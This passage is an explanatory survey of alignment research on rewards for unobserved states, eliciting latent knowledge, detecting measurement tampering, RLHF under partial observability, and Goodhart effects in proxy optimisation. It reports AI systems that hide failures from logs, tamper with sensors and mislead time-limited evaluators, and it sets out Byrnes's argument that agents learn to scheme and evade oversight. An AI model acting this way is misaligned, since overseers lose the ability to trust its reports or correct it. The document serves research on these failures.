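Kosoy therefore defines a state by what the agent would observe under every possible course of action. If two situations would give the same results, with the same probabilities, in every experiment, they count as a single *instrumental state* and must have the same reward. A reward function on these states must also be continuous and respect mixtures. If a state is indistinguishable from a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of B, then

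r(state) = 0.3 · r(A) + 0.7 · r(B)

Kosoy proves that every reward function of this kind corresponds to an experiment. The agent can follow a procedure that always ends eventually and then compute a score from what it observed. The average score equals the reward of the state the world was in when the experiment began. Conversely, every such procedure and scoring rule defines a reward function. The reward depends on a state the agent doesn't directly observe, but it has a definite meaning in any model that predicts the agent's observations.

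An experiment that reveals the hidden state may also damage it. In Kosoy's example, an agent that wants paperclips controls machinery inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look in, but this also makes the machinery move wildly and ruins whatever it has made. The agent has to look sometimes to learn which levers work. After that, it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and make paperclips it doesn't see. An agent that cared only about seeing paperclips wouldn't value these unseen ones.

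Kosoy also gives a learning algorithm that alternates between acting normally and running the experiment, and proves a limit on its regret. The proof covers cases where the agent sees which state it is in but doesn't know what the state is worth. A robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight, for example, can see each ball's colour but must weigh some to find out which metal is heavier. The proof also assumes that the experiment takes a limited time on average and that the world contains no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from.

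That last condition excludes the agent's own destruction. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save a person only by stepping in front of a bullet. If the robot always observes the same blank after it is destroyed, all the futures in which that happens are the same instrumental state and have the same reward, whether or not the person survives. Kosoy discusses ways to handle this case, including having an outside adviser approve irreversible actions, but leaves the proof for later work.

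The designers also have to choose the experiment. If the paperclip reward comes from opening the shutter and looking, a convincing picture of paperclips on the inside of the glass earns as much reward as real ones. A better experiment might be to reach in and bend one. Kosoy's definition allows a reward to distinguish any two situations that some experiment can tell apart, but somebody has to specify that reward. Kosoy leaves open how to extend a reward defined in one model to every other model.

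### Asking the model what it knows

An AI system that predicts the world well might already have information its designers lack. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could extract that information. They imagine a *predictor*, a model trained to forecast what cameras and other sensors will show after a sequence of actions. A planning algorithm then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions may look good because they tamper with the cameras. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, even though the footage doesn't show it.

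In the running example, the system has to keep a diamond safe. People train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but they can supply correct answers only in situations they understand.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* reports the information the predictor has about the diamond. A *human simulator* uses the predictor to work out what the camera will show, then gives the answer a person would give after watching the footage.

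| Situation | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place and visible | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph over the lens | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, which is where people need help. More examples of the first two kinds won't separate them. The strawberry teacher had the same problem, but here people can adjust how the reporter uses the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report* as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls it closely related to ontology identification.

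Designers could try to penalise the human simulator for some feature that the direct translator doesn't share. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one such proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Many different states of the world can produce the same footage, and a direct translator's answers vary with those states, while a human simulator's depend only on the footage. The centre's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers vary as much as the training requires, but they have nothing to do with what really happened. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge, this reporter is also simpler and faster than an honest one, so a general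 preference for simple or fast reporters won't rule it out.

Counterexamples of this type show that a method could fail, but not that it will. Whether training would produce a human simulator depends on the model, the data and the questions.

### Detecting measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies part of this problem experimentally. *Measurement tampering* is when a system makes several measurements indicate success although the intended outcome didn't happen. The paper introduces four collections of texts, in which each text comes with several measurements and a hidden fact they were supposed to reveal.

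| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden fact | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description | Whether a short program leaves the diamond in the vault | Programs built only from actions that can't fool all the measurements |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transactions | Whether an AI in the story really reaches its profit target | Stories in simple language from a narrower range of prompts |
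| Text properties | Whether a revised text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Whether the original text met the condition for adding them | Texts without similar revisions that could have the same effect |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes each test | Whether the program is correct | Programs of at most four lines, without misleading test results |

In the *trusted* examples, which represent cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, the measurements always agree with the hidden fact. In the *untrusted* examples, the measurements are sometimes all positive when the fact is false. For instance, a function that should add two numbers might return twice the first one, which is wrong but passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The task is to tell these *fake positives* from *real positives* without seeing any correct labels for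 the untrusted examples. Given one real and one fake positive, a detector that guesses at random will pick the real one 50 per cent of the time.

Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect signs of the hidden fact. One method uses failed tampering. If a thief fakes the vault's shine but forgets its hardness, the measurements visibly disagree, so no labels are needed to spot the case. A probe can learn to recognize the model's internal activity in such cases, then check for the same signs when all the measurements are positive. Another method removes the model's prediction of "all measurements positive" from its internal activity before training the probe, so the probe has to rely on other information.

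The results varied widely between datasets. With the diamonds, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how well they did. According to its results section, none came close to a probe trained on the correct labels, but according to its summary and discussion, they nearly matched it. With the stories, looking for signs of failed tampering worked best, though it was still far from perfect, and it also helped with the text properties. With the programs, no method beat the simplest baselines, which is discouraging because checking programs was the most realistic of the four tasks. However, even the probe trained on the correct labels did badly there, so the models may have had little useful knowledge to find.

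These experiments are several years old, and the models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no system was trying to evade the detectors.

A later approach uses natural language autoencoders, tools that describe in text what a model internally represents. *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* applies them to models that monitor other AI agents for reward hacking. On some datasets, the descriptions revealed the monitors' knowledge of reward hacking better than their stated verdicts did. However, the monitors' written reasoning was even more useful for finding knowledge missing from the verdicts. The method still faces the problem of choosing between the two reporters, since a fluent description may be wrong, and people can check it only in cases they already understand.

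### Are the right concepts already there?

Optimists can reply that the matching is easier than the theoretical cases suggest. AIXI considers every possible program, however strange, while a real model has to learn patterns that help it predict. Wentworth himself observes that "tree" refers to such a pattern. Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the category. Training also pushes a language model to learn human concepts, because it has to predict what people write about trees, diamonds and happiness. If the concepts are already in the model, designers need only find them, which should take far less information than defining them from scratch.

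The generated stories give this view some support. A probe, which is a simple classifier, was able to separate real profits from faked ones almost perfectly using the model's internal activity when trained with the correct labels, so that activity contained the relevant information in a readable form. The ghost problem may also be less serious than it sounds. Most people who stopped believing in ghosts would still care about their families, because most of their values never depended on ghosts.

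A model can contain the right concept even if its goal, or its reporter, uses a different one. The agent with the webcam might understand strawberries and still have learned to pursue pictures of them. The probe that succeeded with the stories had correct labels for cases of successful tampering, but people won't have those labels.

A concept accurate enough to describe the world may still be too inaccurate to serve as a target. Suppose a diamond detector gives the wrong answer for one plan in 10,000. Someone who tests it on 100 randomly chosen plans has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. A planner that searches through a million plans will find about 100 that fool the detector, and it may prefer those plans if fooling the detector is easier than guarding the diamond. The detector's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the plans that such a search selects.

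How much this matters depends on how hard the system searches and whether the detector's output influences what the system finds. Roger and colleagues did not put detectors under this kind of selection pressure, and they recommend testing them against agents that have an incentive to evade detection. Designers can reduce the pressure by using a detector only to alert people, not as part of the training signal. But if they respond to each alert by discarding the plan and asking for another, they are again selecting for plans that the detector misses.

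## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Training an AI system on a person's judgements of its behaviour selects for whatever she fails to notice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contains an early case, involving an early version of RLHF. An evaluator repeatedly picked the better of two short video clips, and an algorithm looked for the reward function that best explained her choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took her less than an hour.

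The method went wrong when used to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked much like grasping from a single viewpoint. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. This fix was possible because the researchers noticed the problem and knew what information the evaluators lacked.

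### Training for how good things look

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. The standard theory assumes that she sees the whole sequence of states, s, in each attempt. The *return* G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the way. She prefers s to s′ with probability

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β · (G(s) − G(s′)))

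where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β measures how reliably she picks the better attempt. With enough comparisons, a learner can work backwards from these probabilities to G, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

Lang and colleagues change one assumption. The evaluator now receives only observations O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about which sequences of states could have produced them. She compares attempts by their expected return under that belief. A learner that wrongly assumes she saw everything will then learn

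G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Two attempts that leave the same log have the same G_obs, even if different things happened in them. Let J(π) be the average of G under policy π, and J_obs(π) the average of G_obs. The designers want a high J, but RLHF trains for a high J_obs, which measures how good the behaviour looks.

The evaluator's *overestimation error* is the amount by which an attempt looks better than it is, and her *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse:

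E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))  
E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to some reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J, meaning that giving the evaluator a more accurate picture makes its overall performance worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The definition of deceptive inflation mentions only errors and scores, so a system can meet it without intending to deceive anyone.

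Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, although many states may share one. Suppose that the policy RLHF selects isn't truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy doesn't maximise J_obs. Then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the optimal policy. This is because J_obs − J always equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so its average overestimation error must be higher or its average underestimation error lower. The theorem also covers direct preference optimization, an alternative to RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

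### When a silent log beats an honest one

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can stop after the drivers, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with error messages suppressed. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but a failed one with errors suppressed leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

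Installing only the drivers is worth 1, installing both is worth 11, and a visible failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes hidden errors. Let p_H be the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. To her, that silent log is worth

(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H · (5 + r)

A silent log therefore looks better than a reported failure whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r). Suppose half of all CUDA installations succeed, r is 1 and p_H is 0.5.

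| Policy | True value (J) | How good it looks (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors, which is deceptive inflation. When r is 1, the threshold for p_H, the evaluator's probability that a silent log hides a failure, is 5/6, so even an evaluator who is 80 per cent sure of a hidden failure will train the agent to hide failures.

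Greater suspicion can also do harm. Suppose instead that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and that the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. The evaluator correctly values an attempt with errors visible at −2.5, so RLHF selects that attempt even though it usually fails. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, standard RLHF can't find the best policy at any level of suspicion. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while trying with errors suppressed leaves one only after a failure and otherwise produces a visible success, so it looks better than stopping.

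In another example, the log can hide a success instead of a failure. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging reports only errors, so a successful installation of NumPy leaves the same log as not trying. A verbose setting confirms that the installation worked, but it produces a long log that the evaluator dislikes reading. Let p_D be the probability she assigns to NumPy having been installed when the log doesn't mention it. The table again assumes that half of all installations succeed and that the long log carries a penalty of 1.

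| Policy | True value | How good it looks to a sceptic (p_D = 0.1) | How good it looks to a trusting evaluator (p_D = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A sceptical evaluator gets needlessly long logs, while a trusting one gets an agent that never installs NumPy but receives credit for installing it. The switch happens at p_D = 0.3, but RLHF doesn't select the best policy, installing NumPy quietly, on either side of that threshold. To the evaluator, a quiet installation that succeeds looks the same as stopping without installing NumPy, and one that fails looks worse.

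In simulated training runs, the agent's behaviour switched where the formulas predicted, exactly in the CUDA example and with four exceptions in the NumPy one. The evaluator's beliefs stayed fixed, whereas a real evaluator who discovered a hidden failure would become more suspicious. If she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic, and an evaluator with that knowledge would have little need to observe the agent.

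### Correcting for the evaluator's limited view

Part of the trouble comes from the learner's false assumption that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a learner could infer if it knew her beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. They prove that a return function G̃ fits all her choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a harmless constant. Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for each sequence, so im Γ is the set of returns that some reward function could produce. B turns returns into the evaluator's expected returns, so ker B is the set of changes in return that average out to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. The changes in both sets are the *ambiguity*, and they alter what the attempts are worth without altering any of her choices.

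In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both explanations equally likely, the learner could add 100 to the return for success with errors suppressed and subtract 100 from the return for ordinary success. The average would still be 11, so every comparison would be the same, but an agent trained on the altered returns would suppress errors. More comparisons wouldn't distinguish the altered returns from the original ones, just as a complete RLVR training record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. In the NumPy example there is no ambiguity, because the evaluator's other comparisons determine each state's value.

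Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases, two from each example, with a learner that knew the evaluator's exact beliefs. Standard RLHF failed to find the optimal policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of these successes, in a CUDA case, to luck, because the feedback still left the returns ambiguous. In the other CUDA case, the agent still hid errors. The two NumPy successes match the theory's predictions, so the test supports the theory better than the success count suggests, but it is weak evidence of how often the correction would work elsewhere.

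To use the correction, designers would need to know what real evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned returns. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody has a probability in mind for every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features they care about. Designers could also let evaluators see everything in some comparisons, or let them question the system about what it did, though questioning it raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

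### Evaluators who run out of time

The evaluator in these examples can't tell from the log whether a failure was hidden, no matter how long they study it. Other evaluators have all the relevant information but not enough time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with real people.

Wen and colleagues measured how often people were wrong before and after RLHF, using two tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers. In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. They could read the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, a model's answer, and its argument for that answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

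| Task | Source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of human judgements on the same task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions | A model of general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were barely more accurate. In the top row of the table, people did worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, they accepted 41.0 per cent of its answers before and 65.1 per cent after.

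The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that contained subtle errors. Their programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. A detection method that had been nearly perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

The programming result, however, came from training that used no human feedback. Wen and colleagues used the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human judgement, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The stand-in was reasonable, since its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

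The figures are a poor guide to how often current systems mislead people, because the models had seven billion parameters and are now several generations old, and longer time limits might have reduced the errors. But the basic pattern can occur without a human evaluator, since the digit-checking program of Moya and colleagues also came to accept mostly wrong answers.

### When hiding information helps

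In all these cases, training rewards the system for appearances. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that truly shared a person's goals would ever have a reason to hide information from her. In an *assistance game*, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the assistant must learn her preferences. In the partially observable version, each may see only part of the world.

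An action is *observation-interfering* if another action would affect the world and the immediate reward in the same way but tell the person more. Often, a helpful assistant has no reason to interfere. Suppose an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging back on. RLHF, however, can teach an agent to suppress the kind of error message that the log would show.

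Emmons and colleagues find that interference can help when the assistant knows something it can't say. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She can then choose any remaining version without knowing that the assistant edited the list. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it has no private information or can communicate freely.

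The filtered list is shorter, but she can learn more from it if she knows the assistant's policy, because every version left on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense, which accounts for what she can infer from the assistant's policy. They also show that a person who knows the policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs about the world, so interference may leave her less certain but need not give her false beliefs.

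Hiding information can also help an assistant learn what someone wants. For example, a person may be choosing between two computers built for ordinary processing. The assistant will later have to choose for her, so it needs to know whether she would prefer one built for graphics chips. If she picks the better of the two, her choice won't answer that question. The assistant can learn more by making one look like a graphics machine. This is harder to defend than the filtered list because she believes a false description. The assistant wouldn't need to mislead her if she could tell it her preferences.

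The assistant may have another reason to interfere if the person makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the better one has an expected value of 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when the difference in value is larger. With β = 1, the person gets about 3.93 on average after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual, because she makes more mistakes when she knows that the difference is only 1.

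So a line may be missing from a log or a list because the assistant covered something up or because it edited well, and the action alone may not show which. A message channel would let designers ask the assistant to leave the list intact and recommend a version instead. Emmons and colleagues caution that messages take time to read and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a doctoral thesis that uses the same framework, adds that partial observability creates a new difficulty in designing assistants that let people switch them off.

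### Rewards that teach an agent not to get caught

The helpful assistant has the right goal from the start, but a real system gets its goals from training. Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that rewarding only visible behaviour will eventually teach a capable agent to misbehave when nobody can see. He calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's external behaviour and the state of the world, not on the agent's thoughts. Almost every reward in reinforcement learning is behaviourist, including those in RLHF and RLVR.

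A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to break a rule, and its supervisors would notice 80 of the violations. It gains 1 for each violation they miss and loses 5 for each one they notice. Always breaking the rule earns −380, never breaking it earns 0, and breaking it only in the 20 cases they would miss earns 20. Training therefore favours the last policy if the agent can tell the cases apart. Byrnes expects a capable agent to generalise from such experiences and come to see undetected rule-breaking as good. It might then behave well in the laboratory while looking for a chance to copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power.

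Designers could set traps that make the agent think nobody is watching, and punish it for breaking rules. Byrnes replies that the agent would only get better at recognising traps. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes will still walk out if the guards are gone and the door is open. But the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, while an agent develops many of its desires during training. The analogy fits better if the agent has already benefited from breaking rules unnoticed, which Byrnes thinks is inevitable because no supervision is perfect. Traps that catch nearly every early attempt would leave the agent with much less of that experience.

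Byrnes also answers the objection that training should favour "follow the rules" because it is a simpler lesson than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". He points out that game-playing systems can readily learn exceptions that raise their score. For example, they can learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue. He concedes that AI supervisors that improve along with the agent could limit how far it drifts, but he thinks they would still miss some violations and so leave the agent with the goal of not getting caught.

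Byrnes acknowledges that models trained with RLHF don't appear to want to launch coups. He attributes this partly to RLHF being a weak form of reinforcement learning that adds little to the abilities a model gained from reading text. His prediction is mainly about future systems that learn most of their abilities through reinforcement learning. He also admits that his basic argument isn't airtight, because training doesn't always find the policy with the highest reward. This is close to TurnTrout's objection to treating reward as a trained agent's goal. Imperfect supervision clearly can reward selective rule-breaking, but whether an agent would go from there to seeking power depends on how it generalises. Byrnes supports that step with analogies rather than experiments.

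He suggests letting the reward depend partly on what the agent is thinking. *Reward Function Design*, a later essay by Byrnes, explains the idea with a spider. A person who sees a large spider stays afraid after closing her eyes, because the thought of a spider nearby is unpleasant too. If her brain penalised only the sight of the spider, she could solve the problem by closing her eyes. People can also feel proud by imagining that others approve of them, which gives them a reason to behave well when they are alone.

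Byrnes doesn't have a finished design, and he notes that some rewards for internal states, such as curiosity, make the problem worse. Any score based on a system's internal reasoning also puts training pressure on that reasoning, so the system may learn to think in ways that score well without behaving any better.

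## Why a measurable stand-in comes apart from the goal

A measure can fail even when everyone involved can observe it clearly. For example, higher bleach use had correlated with cleaner floors, but the correlation ended once the cleaning robot was rewarded for using bleach.

This effect is usually called *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. A popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Demski and Garrabrant write that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

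*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The definitions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), and the examples about long answers are based on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
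| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal by some error, and high scores are partly large errors | A basketball team that recruits on height alone misses better players who are slightly shorter |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not far outside it | Longer answers are usually better, but a fifty-page answer to a simple question isn't |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative |
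| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the proxy on purpose | A shop pays strangers to write five-star reviews |

The regressional variant is the mildest. Suppose a score M equals the goal G plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. The expected value of the goal for an answer with score m is then

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

If the error varies as much as the goal does, an answer that scores 4 points above the mean is, on average, only 2 points better than the mean. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so selecting more strongly for high scores never does harm. Someone who knows how large the errors are can also discount high scores to correct for them, which is why Demski and Garrabrant think this variant is the easiest to overcome.

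That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 10, but one answer in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points to its score. The top-scoring answer out of ten will usually have a quality of about 9. If there are 10,000 answers, the top scorer will almost certainly be the one with the largest bonus, and its quality will be about 5 on average.

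### What happens to the features a proxy omits

A proxy can also do harm even when it is measured without error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. The person prefers more of every feature, but each one uses up shared resources and has a lowest possible value. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

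Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, but wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. Total utility is the sum of the four features. No feature can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Total utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to 0, which reduces total utility to about 14.1.

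Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in general. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those features slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state couldn't have been final.

The theorem assumes that the proxy always gives more reward for more of what it measures. A robot that must produce ten boxes and gets no reward for an eleventh gains nothing by taking resources from everything else once it has made ten. The theorem also assumes that the measured and unmeasured parts of the goal are subject to a shared limit. If content diversity didn't count against that limit, a recommender could raise revenue without reducing diversity.

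### When the result is worse than doing nothing

A minimum isn't always a disaster, since some omitted features may hardly matter. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when maximising a proxy actually leaves people worse off. He uses an example with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is

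2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each additional unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so a balanced state is best. The total, x + y, is highest at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Suppose that only happiness, x, is measurable, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy pushes x to about 4.25 and y to 0, which lowers the total to about 4.25.

Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. The table also lists the highest total reached along the way, assuming the optimiser lowers y only when it has no spare resources left.

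| Starting state | Total at the start | Highest total on the way | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

In both cases, optimising the proxy helps at first because the optimiser is using spare resources. After that, every gain in x reduces y, and each further unit of x reduces it by more. Near the end, a small gain in x reduces y by 19 times as much. Someone who starts at (3, 3) and lets the optimiser finish loses 1.75, while someone who starts at (2, 2) gains 0.25 but could have gained 2 by stopping earlier.

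Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition for serious harm, which Neth calls Compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the resource constraint allows must be compact, ignoring the features' lower limits. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the resource constraint or is worse than that level. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example, if y could fall to −10, the optimiser would lower it to −10 to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7.

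Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted features can fall. Compactness holds in the example, but someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because y cannot fall below 0.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even when utility has one. Suppose a formula maps all the totals into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. Maximising x still leads to the same bad corner, but Compactness now fails, because every state has a utility of at least 0 and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the features' lower limits are ignored.

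He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

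Minimal Balance holds throughout the example because the best state has y at 3.32. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), so it correctly distinguishes the loss from the gain. Actual Balance also depends only on how the states rank, so squeezing the totals doesn't affect it.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Under the theorem, omitted features go to their minimum, so the condition only has to add that this minimum is worse than the present. It is useful because it gives designers a question they can try to answer without measuring everything. A university department that rewards the number of papers could ask whether any number of insignificant papers would be better than its present output. If not, pursuing the reward far enough will do harm. None of these results establishes how far that is or how long it takes.

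### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

It can be worth spending resources to measure the true goal. Neth defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the utility people give up by maximising the proxy instead of the true goal. In the example, this loss is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39, so measuring beauty as well is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.39 in utility. But often nobody knows how to measure the true goal, and Neth considers three other responses.

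Neth argues that consistent preferences are not necessarily good ones, since an AI system with perfectly consistent preferences could still kill everyone. This is a reply to the claim, sometimes made by decision theorists, that an agent needs only consistent preferences because anyone who has them already acts as if maximising some utility function.

Another response is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. At (4, 2), for example, resources spent on y add four times as much utility as resources spent on x, so the proxy should change. They prove that if the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features, and the robot holds all the others constant, the world converges to the best possible state. Neth objects that people would have to measure every feature and its effect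 on true utility, and that they use a proxy because they can't. Holding unmeasured features constant is just as difficult.

He is more optimistic about what he calls "chill optimization", in which people maximise the best proxy they have, stop as soon as things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best result, but it needs much less information, because people only have to know whether things are improving. In the example, it would stop the optimiser at a total of 6.58 or 6, depending on where it starts.

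Even that can be hard to know, because the harm may appear years after the decision that caused it, or an unrelated disaster may make a useful policy look harmful. People must also be able to switch an AI system off. Still, this is the most practical of the three. Combining several proxies can make it safer, although all of them may miss the same feature.

### When a weaker incentive works better

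*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies a related problem in pay, where workers divide their effort between tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

In a simple version, an hour of test preparation is worth p to the school and an hour of other teaching is worth q. The school can pay a bonus only for test preparation, and each extra hour the bonus attracts displaces k hours of other teaching. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per hour is

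b = p − k · q

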